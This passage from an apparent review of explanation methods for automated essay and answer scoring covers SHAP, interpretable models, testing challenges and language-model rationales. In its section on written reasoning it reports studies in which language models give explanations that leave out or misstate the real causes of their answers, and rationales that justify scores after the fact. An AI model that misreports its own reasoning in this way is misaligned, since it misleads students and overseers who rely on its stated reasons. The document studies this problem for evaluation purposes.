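For any pair of models, at most 125 condensed patterns kept over 90% of the variation in the activations. The matches differed between models in a sensible way. Rhetorical relations made up 41% of the matched feature groups for the organisation model but only 23% for the main idea model, while word lists made up 26% for the language model and 13% for the organisation model. If these matches are real, the organisation model holds information about how clauses relate to each other and does not treat an essay as an unordered collection of words.

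All four models also had patterns that matched simple statistics, most likely the number of paragraphs. More worryingly, many matched groups included information about the school, such as its ethnic make-up. Fiacco and colleagues looked at the essays and found that those on some questions came from only a few schools. They think the models were probably responding to the topic and not to the students' background. That is plausible, but the overlap between topic and school would also hide a real bias.

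A correlation of 0.2 is a low threshold, since it means that two things share only 4% of their variation. The comparison of the language and support models tested 38 patterns against 38 feature groups, or 1,444 possible matches, using only 72 essays. With so few essays, roughly 130 matches would reach the threshold by chance. Fiacco and colleagues recognise that this comparison was noisy. The larger comparisons, with up to 407 essays, are much less affected.

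A match also does not show that the network uses the information. In one of the published examples, a pattern in the main idea model correlated at 0.75 with a group of simple statistics, including sentence length and the numbers of words and paragraphs, but at only −0.13 with the scores. To find out what the scores depend on, researchers would have to alter a pattern inside the network and see whether the scores change, which this study did not do.

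### Why an explanation can be correct and still mislead

When features overlap, a SHAP explanation can describe a model's arithmetic exactly and still be bad advice for a student. In the earlier example of speaking speed, two formulas predicted human marks almost equally well, but one gave syllables per second a weight of −0.21 and the other gave it 0. For a candidate one standard deviation faster than average on both measures of speed, the standard version of SHAP gives each measure a credit equal to its weight. The candidate's syllable rate therefore lowered the score under one formula and made no difference under the other. Both explanations describe their formulas accurately, but neither gives the candidate any information about speaking.

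The result also depends on how the software fills in missing features. Suppose a model uses word count but ignores the number of paragraphs, and the two always rise together. If the software draws the missing values at random from other essays, word count gets all the credit, but the model has to score impossible essays, such as one with 50 words and 12 paragraphs. If the software fills in only values that fit the known ones, the number of paragraphs reveals the word count, and each feature gets half the credit even though the model ignores the number of paragraphs.

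Developers can reduce the overlap among features by deleting some, but the explanation then depends on which ones they keep. In their SHAP study, Kumar and Boulanger deleted one feature from every pair that correlated above 0.7, always the one in the later column of their data. The order of the columns could therefore determine whether a student gets a comment about repeated verbs or about something else.

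Every attribution is also a comparison with a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the attribution's sign. If a model adds 0.004 points for each word, the length of a 300-word essay raises its score by 0.4 compared with essays that average 200 words, but lowers it by 0.4 compared with essays that average 400. In the integrated gradients example, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 would cut the input's credit from 1 to 0, because the score does not change above 0.5. Parekh and colleagues chose an all-zero baseline because an empty essay should get no marks, but their memory network did not give empty essays a zero.

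Highlighting a word also does not explain why it affected the score. Manabe and Hagiwara (2021), in *EXPATS*, a toolkit for building scoring models, used gradients to highlight the words that influenced a BERT model's essay scores. Misspellings such as "ting" stood out in an essay with a low score, and uncommon words such as "predators" stood out in essays with high scores. They concluded that the model was making "reasonable decisions". But "predators" might have stood out because it was apt, rare or long, and only aptness is a good reason for a higher mark. The highlighting was plausible, but it did not show that the model's reasons were good.

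More recent work has not settled which method to trust. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, compared eight methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, on a relative of BERT that classifies film reviews. No method was best on every measure. Plain gradients came first on two of the four measures of faithfulness and last on another. The words SHAP highlighted were closest to those human annotators had picked, but it ranked fourth, seventh, seventh and last on the faithfulness measures. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT as the most faithful overall, although it came first on only one of the four.

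Many of the differences were small, and the texts were film reviews, not essays. Still, a company that chose its method by asking teachers which highlights looked right could easily pick one of the less faithful methods. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, make a similar complaint about feedback tools that explain a grade by pointing to the rubric. Researchers rarely check whether such explanations reflect how the tool arrived at the grade, though people assume they do.

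### Should anybody explain a black box at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She argued mainly that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell which. In Kumar and Boulanger's test, the explanations missed nearly half of the changes larger than a tenth of a point, which supports her argument.

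Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. In scoring, readable models were only slightly less accurate on ETS's speaking test, but the gap was larger on short science answers and the South African children's stories. These results do not contradict Rudin's claim about meaningful features, because an essay must first be converted into such features, and much of the loss in accuracy may occur at that step.

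Rudin's claim should hold for Kumar and Boulanger's networks, because they work from named features. The two studies compare the networks with each other, with a baseline that always guesses 4, and with other researchers' systems, but not with an ordinary regression on the same features. A model anyone could read might have scored the patience essays just as well, which would have made SHAP unnecessary.

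The best reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be useful without being reliable enough to justify a mark. A developer can treat it as a lead and check it by changing the essay and rescoring it. SHAP's finding about sentence fragments is useful in this way even if half of its other findings are wrong, because anybody with access to the network can add a few fragments to an essay and score it again. A student with a low mark usually cannot run that experiment. Readable models need the same checks because overlapping features can make their weights misleading, as they did for length in the informed committee's formula.

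## How much specialist knowledge do these methods demand, and who can use the results?

Explaining a score takes expertise both to produce the explanation and to understand it well enough to act on it. Reducing the effort for the producer often increases it for the reader, and vice versa. Kumar and Boulanger took their features from free software instead of designing them, but their readers have to work out what words about fetching and carrying have to do with good writing. By contrast, ETS designed e-rater's features around qualities that teachers recognise.

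### The work of building an explanation

| Method | Who does what | What a reader needs | Time or cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-set weights | Linguists and programmers design the features, and writing experts weight them | Arithmetic, and knowledge of what each feature counts | One day for each committee of five |
| Constrained regression | Language specialists design the features, a statistician tunes the constraints, and a subject expert reviews the result | The same, plus caution about overlapping features | None |
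| Additive curves | Subject experts list right and wrong ideas for each question, and a machine-learning specialist fits the curves | Patience with graphs, up to 310 for one question | None |
| Attributions to features or words | An analyst picks a method and a baseline, runs the software and interprets the output | Knowledge of the baseline, the overlaps and the technical names | None |

Each committee that weighted e-rater's features took up a total of five working days of experts' time. If an expert costs $1,000 a day and each of 100 questions needs its own committee, the committees would cost $500,000, far less than the $15 million to $20 million a year that Texas says it would cost to mark essays by hand. A large testing programme could therefore afford to consult experts about its formula. Designing the features probably costs far more, but published accounts don't include that cost.

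A constraint such as the lasso saves time only after somebody has built the features. The specialist chose 12 speech features by hand and the lasso selected 25, both from the same set of 75. The software for checking such models also takes years of work. *User-centered & Robust Open-source Software* (Madnani and Loukina, 2020) describes five years of developing and maintaining RSMTool, the ETS program that shows whether a feature's weight has the wrong sign. RSMTool draws on language processing, machine learning and educational measurement, and few people are trained in all three.

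In *Automated Scoring*, a position paper from ETS, Madnani and Cahill (2018) say that a more interpretable system takes more money and time, which researchers might have to negotiate with the business side of their company. The business side wants an engine that is quick to build and cheap to run. Open-ended questions make this conflict worse because an engine that scores them is likely to cost more and may also be less transparent.

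Language models remove much of the work of designing features by hand, and Casabianca and colleagues say this is partly why generative AI appeals to testing organisations. But explanations of a score refer to those features, so a company that stops designing them saves money but loses the terms it could have used to explain its scores.

### The work of reading one

To understand an e-rater score, a teacher has to know that "organisation" means the number of expected parts the program found. SHAP results take more knowledge to interpret. Kumar and Boulanger's analysis lists the features that mattered for a particular essay and the range of values over which each feature raises or lowers the score. It also includes a model that estimates how much a revision would raise the score. To use these results safely, a reader has to know what the baseline is and which features overlap. The reader also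 has to be sceptical of the estimated gain, because the researchers' own trial revision gained far more than they forecast.

Dhaini and colleagues asked 20 people to try their toolkit for comparing attribution methods. Participants with more experience of language processing found the results easier to interpret, but those with less experience rated the toolkit higher on most other criteria. These ratings are opinions about the software and do not show whether either group drew correct conclusions from an explanation.

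Reading can be slow even when every step is in plain English. Kim and colleagues, in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, had seven people with PhD-level training and teaching experience judge whether a student's short answer contained a given statement. Each judged 150 pairs of answers and statements, which took between two and a half and three and a half hours, or 60 to 84 seconds a pair. The scoring system they were helping to test usually checks 15 statements per answer. At that pace, redoing all the checks for one answer would take a person 15 to 21 minutes, or somewhat less once they knew the answer. That is practical for a single appeal but not for millions of answers.

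### What different people want from an explanation

Kim and colleagues derive people's needs from the research literature on assessment and call for field studies to test them. Madnani and Cahill write as developers of scoring systems. The two accounts agree on most points, but neither is a survey of what students or teachers say they want.

**Test takers who may contest a score.** A test can decide whether somebody gets a university place, a visa or a teaching licence. According to Madnani and Cahill, test takers want the engine to measure what a trained human marker would, and want to know why they got their score and how to raise it next time. Kim and colleagues add that candidates or their representatives should be able to trace the steps behind a score and correct any that are faulty. A readable formula makes this partly possible. If e-rater missed an essay's conclusion, somebody could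 add it to the count of the essay's parts and recalculate the score. SHAP could show that organisation lowered the score, but it wouldn't identify a step to correct.

A candidate who only wants the right mark may do better to ask for a human re-mark, since marking a short answer again should take much less than 15 minutes. The explanation would then be most useful for deciding whether to ask. It could also show that the same fault had affected other people, which re-marking one answer would not.

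A student practising at home needs feedback that shows how the work differs from what it should be. *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment* (Morris, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, where fewer than 15% of open-ended answers get a grade and fewer than 4% get any feedback. Without automated comments, even imperfect ones, students would therefore often get none. A wrong comment also does less harm during practice than in an exam.

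But a learner may receive the same bad advice every week. Madnani and Cahill say that teachers want feedback that does not lead students away from what they are supposed to be learning. A faithful explanation can still do this. "Your essay was too short" may be the real reason for a low score, yet the student may learn from it to pad. Learners need both a faithful explanation and a model that rewards the right things, which is a harder requirement than developers face when they are only looking for faults.

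Kim and colleagues point out that, besides looking for faults, test developers could use explanations to see which parts of a scoring engine they can reuse for a new question, or to find out why a model has become less accurate as the population of test takers changes.

Developers also disagree among themselves about what to optimise. Madnani and Cahill imagine researchers removing slow, complicated features that add little accuracy. The test's writers may object because the engine no longer measures something the rubric asks for. The lasso makes the same kind of cut automatically. This shortens the explanation, but any quality that is no longer measured is missing from both the score and the explanation. A subject expert who reviews only the remaining features could easily overlook the omission, which is a reason to show reviewers the rejected features too.

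Universities, school districts and immigration authorities use scores in bulk. They need evidence that the scores mean what the test's makers say and that the scoring engine does not favour one group. Thousands of explanations of individual scores would not give them that evidence. They can detect a difference between groups by comparing the engine's marks with human marks, as ETS did with essays from mainland China. Explanations become useful when these institutions want to know what caused the difference.

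Teachers also worry about how the scores will be used. Madnani and Cahill point out that somebody might judge teachers by scores meant to measure their students' writing. Explaining exactly how the engine calculated each score would not make that use valid.

### The 2023 mathematics challenge

The American government has offered prizes for explanations. The National Center for Education Statistics runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the national test for which Ben-Simon and Bennett's committees weighted e-rater's features. In 2023 the center invited teams to score answers to ten open-ended mathematics questions. More than a dozen teams took part and three won awards, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023).

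The judges first read each team's technical report and looked at accuracy only if the report met requirements for transparency and fairness. There was also a separate award for explanation. According to Morris and colleagues, whose Vanderbilt University team won one of the two grand prizes for scoring, teams competing for this award had to interpret their models clearly in terms of the construct and look for bias and for questions that worked differently for different groups of students.

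Mark Schneider and John Whitmer of the Institute of Education Sciences wrote that "none of the winning teams satisfactorily addressed the issue," in an article that Sobieski (2023) copied to a mailing list about mathematics on the web. Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that no submission met the criteria for interpretability. They must mean the criteria for the separate award, since a team that failed the initial check could not have won a scoring prize.

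Morris and colleagues trained their models on about 251,000 answers and tested them on about 28,000 more. On nine of the ten questions, the models' agreement with human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was within 0.05 of the agreement between two humans.

Schneider and Whitmer do not say what the teams' explanations lacked, but the Vanderbilt entry had many parts to explain. For questions with too many low-scoring answers, a simple classifier first gave the lowest mark to some answers that seemed certain to deserve it. A fine-tuned DeBERTa network scored the rest. Good answers were scarce, so the network's training data included paraphrases of them by another language model. For most questions, the network also received the student's responses to other parts of the same problem, in a format the team designed by hand.

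To explain a low mark, the team would first have to find out whether it came from the classifier or the network. If it came from the network, they would have to separate the effect of the written answer from that of the student's other responses. The team put a great deal of specialist work into this design, but they did so to improve accuracy. The runner-up, Cengiz Zopluoglu of the University of Oregon, explored 18 language models for each of the ten questions, or 180 in all.

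Only one team did not use a language model, and its entry did not reach the accuracy threshold on any question. One entry cannot show that readable models are unable to score mathematics well, especially since a system without a language model can still be unreadable. But the result gave other teams little reason to try a simpler design.

An earlier challenge on reading questions, in 2021, suggests that the initial check was not very demanding. NAGB's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), a set of meeting papers from the board that oversees NAEP, reports that 25 teams registered and 15 finished. NCES's scorers judged the teams' reports for transparency, explainability and fairness before anybody assessed the accuracy of the scoring, and eliminated three submissions. The most accurate of the 12 that passed used networks such as BERT. A clear description of how a team had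 built its model was apparently enough to pass, even if nobody could explain an individual score.

That check also failed to rule out unfair scoring. On some of the reading questions, the organisers found significant bias in the scores of students who were still learning English, though they found no such bias in mathematics. In both subjects they compared scores across groups, which did not require them to understand the models.

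NAEP reports results for groups, not individual children, so no child could have used an explanation to contest a score. The failure mattered mainly to developers and officials. A programme that reports individual marks would have needed more from the explanations.

### Do explanations change how far students trust a score?

For *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation* (2023), Conijn, Kahr and Snijders first asked students what they needed from an explanation, then designed two kinds. One described in full text how the scoring system worked in general, and the other stated how accurate it was. The researchers compared students who received these explanations with students who received none, and found no effect on trust or motivation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially the gap between the grade students expected and the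 one the system gave them.

Neither explanation told students why their own essay got its grade, so a more specific one might have worked. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that a general notice about the algorithm will reassure people. When explanations are evaluated by asking students whether they trust the system, the answers may mostly reflect whether the students liked their grades, so a fair comparison has to account for the grade each student expected.

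A more recent study did find an effect on trust. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a poster from an April 2026 conference, reports that people's self-reported trust in a language model's essay scores rose significantly after they learned about the SHAP mechanism. The effect did not depend on their level of computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could carry out.

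The rise in trust could be good news for SHAP, but it could also be misplaced. If people trusted the scores more because they had understood the method and found it sound, those with stronger computational skills might have responded differently. No such difference appeared, but this is weak evidence because small studies often miss such differences. Still, SHAP can be applied to a bad scoring model as easily as to a good one, so learning how it works is not by itself a reason to believe the scores.

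The two studies used different explanations and different scoring systems, so they do not contradict each other. Neither settles the more important question of whether an explanation helps people trust correct scores and doubt wrong ones. Researchers could test this by giving readers a mixture of correct and deliberately wrong scores, with and without explanations. They could give another group convincing explanations that had nothing to do with how the scoring system worked. If that group became as trusting as the readers given real explanations, the trust would be coming from the wording.

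Specialists can also trust an explanation too readily, as Manabe and Hagiwara did with the words highlighted for their BERT model. Kim and colleagues warn that interpretable systems can create a "false sense of validity and trustworthiness" if nobody audits them. A school could easily buy a scoring engine for its explanations without assigning anyone to read them.

### Putting the numbers into words

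A language model could put attributions into plain language for ordinary readers who cannot interpret them. The toolkit by Dhaini and colleagues sends the numbers from a method such as SHAP to a language model, by default a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, which describes them in prose. The researchers do not ask why the classifier made its decision, because the language model might invent a reason.

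This feature could help readers who struggle with charts and technical names, and it could put the explanation into a parent's first language. But the benefit is untested, because Dhaini and colleagues ran their 20-person study before adding the feature, and the toolkit is for general text classifiers, not scoring engines.

The translation can go wrong even if the attributions are correct. The earlier essay scored 4.2 against a baseline of 3.0, with 0.9 of the difference due to length and 0.3 to vocabulary. A faithful translation would be "Your essay scored 1.2 points above the baseline, mostly because of its length." A language model might instead write that the essay "develops its ideas fully and uses precise vocabulary". That sounds more like a teacher, but it replaces each proxy with the quality the proxy was supposed to represent, so the student would not learn that the engine had rewarded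 length.

Advice such as "write more to raise your score" is a different error, because SHAP divides up the score an essay received and does not predict what a revised essay would get. The engine might stop giving credit for length beyond 300 words, or the extra sentences might add mistakes.

A program could catch some of these errors by checking that every feature named in the text appears in the attributions, with the right sign and roughly the right size. It could not correct the attributions, and a sentence based on a wrong attribution sounds just as confident as one based on a right one. Dhaini and colleagues also have the language model describe the results of their faithfulness tests, which might warn readers who understand what those tests measure.

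For a model with two features, a fixed template could produce a faithful explanation without risk of inventing anything. A language model is more useful when there are hundreds of features, but it has to leave most of them out. If an explanation covers only three of the 282 features in Kumar and Boulanger's network, a student cannot tell how much the other 279 contributed to the score unless the explanation also gives their combined contribution.

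## Do a language model's written reasons explain the score it gave?

A language model that marks an answer can also write reasons for the mark if the developer simply asks for them in the prompt. The model returns a short paragraph, called a rationale, that cites the rubric, quotes the student and identifies what is missing. Nobody has to design features, choose weights or turn a chart into advice, and a student who can read the rationale can dispute it.

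A language model writes its rationale by predicting likely text, as it does with everything else it writes. It does not work from a readable record of how it arrived at the score. The rationale may still be accurate, but it can read well even when it is not.

### Where the reasons come from

Language models write one token at a time, and what they have already written influences what comes next, so it matters whether the score or the reason comes first.

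In *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment* (2023), Li, Gui and colleagues, some of whom worked at the British exam board AQA, tried three prompts on ChatGPT. Every prompt contained the question, the rubric, the student's answer and a list of "key elements" a good answer should include. In the simplest, they asked what score the answer should get and why. In a longer version, they told ChatGPT to spell out which key elements the answer matched and which rubric rule applied. In the last, they added sample answers marked by examiners, each with a score followed by a rationale, and left ChatGPT to continue the pattern.

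With that last prompt, ChatGPT writes the score before the rationale, so the rationale cannot have influenced the score. The rationale could still be true, since the same qualities of the answer may have shaped both. But once the model has written "2 points", it will write a justification for 2 points, whatever led to that score.

Developers can reverse the order and ask for the reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The score can then depend on the reasoning, but it does not have to. The student's answer is still part of the input, and its length or phrasing may affect the score regardless of the reasoning.

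Li and colleagues also used a method that separates the score from the reason entirely. ChatGPT's scores were often wrong, so they gave it the human mark along with the answer and asked only for the reason. They then trained a smaller model, Long T5, on the resulting scores and rationales. This system, *AERA*, is cheaper to run than ChatGPT, and a school could host it locally. Its QWK with human markers was 11% higher than ChatGPT's, and human evaluators found the two systems' rationales comparable.

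Long T5 therefore learned to imitate ChatGPT's justifications of marks, including some marks that ChatGPT had not chosen. Nothing in the training rewarded Long T5 for describing its own calculation. Li and colleagues chose which rationales to train it on by assuming that a rationale supported its score if the score was correct. This assumption is generous, since in an illustration of their method, one response gets 1 point for a piece of information that, according to the rationale, "is not relevant".

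*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) takes a similar approach to essays, training a small model on a larger one's reasons. Large models were poor at scoring the essays directly but wrote good rationales when given the exact scores, which makes them useful for producing training data. However, a model that would have given an essay a 2 can apparently write a good case for a 4, so the quality of a rationale is no evidence that its reasons produced the score.

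### Building the reason before the score

A year after AERA, several of the same researchers tried to tie the reasons more closely to the marks. In *Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees for Generating Rationale* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), they ask GPT-4 several times whether a student's answer addresses each key element, and record how often the reply is yes. If 60% of the replies are yes for one element and 70% for another, the combination yes-yes has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, higher than any other combination. A short program can then use the marking rubric to convert that combination into two points.

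"Two elements present, so two points" is a faithful explanation of this step because it is the calculation. It does not explain why GPT-4 marked an element as present, but a teacher could check each of these decisions against the student's answer.

The researchers then turned these combinations into prose and used them to train Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from Mistral, to write rationales by itself. For each training answer, they chose the combination whose mark was closest to the human mark, even if GPT-4 had rated another combination more likely. In a second round, they trained Mixtral to prefer rationales that led to the human mark over those that led to a different one. This training teaches the model to reach the human mark but not to report how it did so.

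A separate program reads Mixtral's rationale and extracts the mark, so the final score comes from the text. This doesn't guarantee that the rationale is faithful, because the researchers' training rationales state the mark explicitly. The program could extract that mark without using the rest of the rationale.

### Does asking for reasons change the accuracy of the score?

The same experiment compared these systems with DeBERTa, fine-tuned to give scores without reasons. The averages cover six science questions, four from a public collection and two from biology exams:

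| Scoring method | Exact matches with human marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, score only | 75% | 0.84 |
| AERA, score and rationale | 58% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, yes-or-no checks | 65% | 0.73 |
| Mixtral, rationale | 73% | 0.82 |

Li and colleagues report a 38% improvement in QWK over AERA. Much of it comes from one biology question with only 358 training answers, on which AERA's QWK was 0.00. Without that question, the average QWK is 0.72 for AERA, 0.83 for Mixtral and 0.84 for DeBERTa, and the improvement shrinks to 16%. Mixtral beat DeBERTa on two of the six questions.

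A rationale-writing system can therefore perform nearly as well as an ordinary classifier, though Mixtral is far larger than DeBERTa. The table cannot show how much writing reasons helps or hurts performance, because the systems also differ in size and training. Measuring that effect requires having one model score the same answers with and without a request for reasons.

Such comparisons have given mixed results. Casabianca and colleagues cite research in which chain-of-thought prompting made essay scoring more accurate, especially when the prompt included worked examples. Hardy found that it made little difference on short answers. It did not significantly improve GPT-4's judgments of how well young students had revised their essays. On physics answers, another prompt raised accuracy by 20% to 30% over plain chain-of-thought prompting. But that prompt also explained the rubric in detail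 and made the model select the relevant part of the answer first, so the reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

Casabianca and colleagues' own trial at ETS shows that a readable comment can accompany a less accurate mark. They gave an early version of GPT-4 the rubric and asked for a score and bullet-point feedback in a single prompt. They compared its scores with e-rater's on essays from three tests:

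| Test | GPT-4 and human (QWK) | e-rater and human (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, for graduate admission | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core, for trainee teachers | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 |

E-rater had an advantage because it was trained on human marks, while GPT-4 was given no marked examples. Unlike an ordinary formula, GPT-4 did not always give an essay the same score on repeated runs, even with its temperature set to zero, which should minimise variation. It could therefore give the same essay a 3 on one run and a 4 on another, and write a rationale for each score.

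In 2023, Li and colleagues sampled ChatGPT's output repeatedly and found that rationales accompanying the same score were similar in meaning. We would expect this if the model picks a score and then justifies it, but also if it interprets the answer differently on different runs and bases both the score and the rationale on that interpretation. The similarity alone doesn't show which of these happens.

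If asking a language model for reasons changes its scores, the reasoning text probably affects them. Reasoning written before the score must affect it to be a faithful explanation, but the text could influence the score and still leave out the main cause.

### General evidence on written reasoning

Research outside education has shown that language models can leave out the causes of their answers when they explain them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions. They often wrote step-by-step arguments for (A) even when it was wrong, and the arguments did not mention the pattern.

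Those models are old, and the researchers had planted the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, found a similar fault without planting anything. The researchers asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Weaker models such as GPT-4o mini did this more often than strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it would be wrong to assume that current models are as unreliable as those of 2023.

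Neither experiment involved marking, but a model could similarly give long essays higher marks and attribute those marks to the quality of the argument. Researchers can check a rationale as they would check SHAP's findings, by changing the essay and scoring it again. If the rationale says that an essay lost a mark because it has no conclusion, they can add one and see whether the score rises. They can also pad an essay whose rationale never mentions length and see whether the score stays the same.

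Reading the rationales cannot replace such tests. *AERA Chat* (2024) describes a website where people can check automated marks and the rationales for them. Its designers wanted to make this checking easier because human annotation is expensive, and developers usually rely instead on rationales from language models, which are often unreliable. But checking a rationale against the student's answer can't show whether it explains how the model reached the mark. If a model marks an answer down because it misread it, and reports that misreading, its rationale is faithful even though it is wrong about the answer. An examiner would want to see that rationale because it shows why the mark is wrong.

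This distinction complicates a proposal by Casabianca and colleagues, who want testing companies to collect a model's chain-of-thought output and have experts compare it with the construct and with human annotations. They include the results in the evidence that a score is valid. Such a review could expose a model that misunderstands the rubric. But if the reasons look good, that shows the model can write like a trained marker, and the experts would still need evidence that it marks like one.

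### Deleting the sentences that supposedly mattered

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested what models identify as the basis for a score. The scores were for teachers' lessons rather than students' answers, but both tasks involve marking a text against a rubric. Experts had divided elementary mathematics lessons into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes each and rated the teacher's feedback to students from 1 to 7. The researchers set aside 1,230 of these segments for testing.

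They fine-tuned eight scorers, the base and large versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa V3, and used SHAP to divide each score among the sentences of the transcript. They also prompted nine language models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mixtral in two, Qwen3 in three, and two versions of Mistral Small. These models scored each segment after seeing one example of each score. In a second prompt, they gave the models the transcript and a score and asked for the numbers of the ten sentences that had influenced the score most.

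The two approaches picked very different sentences. Bueno and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sentences on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.085. For comparison, two lists of ten have an index of 0.05 (1 ÷ 19) if they share one sentence and 0.11 (2 ÷ 18) if they share two. Two lists of ten drawn at random from a segment of 150 sentences would share about 0.7 of a sentence on average, so the overlap was not much better than chance.

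To find out which sentences really mattered, the researchers deleted the ten on each list one at a time and had the same model score what remained. For six of the models they also deleted random sentences of similar length. In this table, a positive change means that the score fell. The last column divides the change by the standard deviation of the model's own scores:

| Model | Average error | Change after deleting ten chosen sentences | Change after deleting ten random ones | Chosen change ÷ spread of scores |
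|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, SHAP | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| ALBERT base, SHAP | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| DeBERTa V3 large, SHAP | 0.96 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 235B, own list | 1.67 | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own list | 1.63 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Small, own list | 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' rationales. The raw score changes after sentences were deleted do not clearly support that conclusion. Qwen3 235B, a language model, had the largest average change of the 17 scorers, at 0.0388 per deletion, compared with 0.0329 for BERT large. Even for BERT large, deleting all ten sentences moved the score by only a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

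The effects of the individual deletions are more favourable to SHAP. If a list starts with the most influential sentence, the first deletion should lower the score most. For BERT large, the first deletion did have the largest effect, 0.080, and the effects then shrank steadily to 0.014 for the tenth. For Qwen3 235B, the first deletion lowered the score by only 0.031, while the tenth lowered it by 0.141, more than a third of the total drop. Until that last deletion, the total drop was smaller for Qwen3 than for BERT large.

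SHAP also does better when changes in score are measured against the spread of each model's scores. The fine-tuned models gave nearly every segment a score close to 4, so their scores had little room to change, while the prompted language models used much more of the scale. Across all 17 models, the ten deletions shifted the fine-tuned models' scores by 0.24 to 1.08 of their own standard deviations, and the language models' scores by 0.04 to 0.34. This comparison is rough, since some of the spread in a language model's scores may be noise, but it supports the researchers' conclusion better than the averages they emphasise.

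Opposite effects also cancel out in those averages. If deleting one sentence lowers a score by 0.2 and deleting another raises it by 0.2, the average change is zero, even though both sentences affected the score. This could easily happen, because the same lesson can contain both good and bad feedback. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, would avoid the problem.

The comparison also involves different scorers, since SHAP explained the fine-tuned models and the lists came from the language models. The researchers never computed SHAP for a language model, so they could not say whether it would explain Qwen3's scores better than Qwen3's own list did. The small overlap between the lists could occur even if both were accurate, because the two scorers may have relied on different sentences.

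One part of the experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers deleted the sentences that SHAP had identified as important for a fine-tuned model, then had a language model score the transcript. The first deletion often changed the score a lot, after which the scores stabilized. Deleting the sentences that the language models had listed had little effect on the fine-tuned models' scores. These results suggest that a language model may respond strongly to sentences it does not list, and they are the best evidence in the study against treating the lists as explanations of the scores.

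But the models were told that an expert had given the score, although it came from one of the models, and were asked which sentences had influenced it. A language model that followed this instruction would look for sentences that an expert would notice. The prompt therefore called for a plausible explanation rather than the model's own reasons, so it is not surprising that the answers were not fully faithful.

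The examples fit this reading. Sentences that only the language models selected include "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side", which sounds like feedback. Those that SHAP selected for the fine-tuned models include "635." and "1, 2, 3." A teacher would find the language models' selections much more sensible. But if the fine-tuned models did respond to a bare number, SHAP identified this correctly, and it is a reason not to use those models.

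The models' poor accuracy was already a good reason not to use them. Guessing the same mark for every segment gives an average error of 0.96. The fine-tuned models' errors ranged from 0.96 to 1.00, and the language models did worse, with errors from 1.02 to 1.98. Only one expert rated each segment, so nobody knows how much of the error comes from the raters. Even if SHAP explained the scores faithfully, the models that produced them showed no skill at judging feedback.

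The study also provides weaker evidence about written reasons than its conclusion suggests, because the models wrote none. They returned lists of numbers, and sometimes a list was still the wrong length after as many as ten attempts. Prose might be more faithful than such a list, since it can explain that two sentences matter only in combination or that something is missing, though a deletion test could not check the second kind of claim. Bueno and colleagues acknowledge that deletion disrupts the conversation in a transcript, which may affect language models more than the other scorers.

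### Looking for the rubric inside the model

A rationale often names criteria, as in "good vocabulary, but weak grammar". If that rationale is faithful, the model should have an internal representation of grammar that affects the score separately from vocabulary. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for such representations in 25 open models from 14 families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Falcon3, Granite, OLMo and SmolLM. The models ranged from 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

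The models scored 75 answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. The answers came from three tasks: short factual answers of about 47 words, emails of about 117 and essays of about 214. Human raters had given each answer an overall mark. The rubric has six criteria, though no task uses all of them.

Huang and colleagues began with probing, which tests whether information is present in a network's activations. They recorded the activations just before the model wrote its score and used regression to predict the human mark from them. They predicted each answer's mark with a regression fitted only to the other answers. They repeated this for each layer, or processing step, of the network.

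R² is the share of the variation in marks that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. At the best layer, the mean R² across the models was 0.43 for short answers, 0.63 for emails and 0.77 for essays. Picking the best of up to 42 layers inflates these figures. After a strict correction for this, the results were still better than chance in all 25 models for essays and in 22 for emails, but in only nine for short answers.

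So the models contained information about the quality of the longer answers, but they may not have used it. R² had typically fallen by about a third by the last layer, and the median correlation between the models' own scores and the human marks was only 0.41.

### Pushing one criterion at a time

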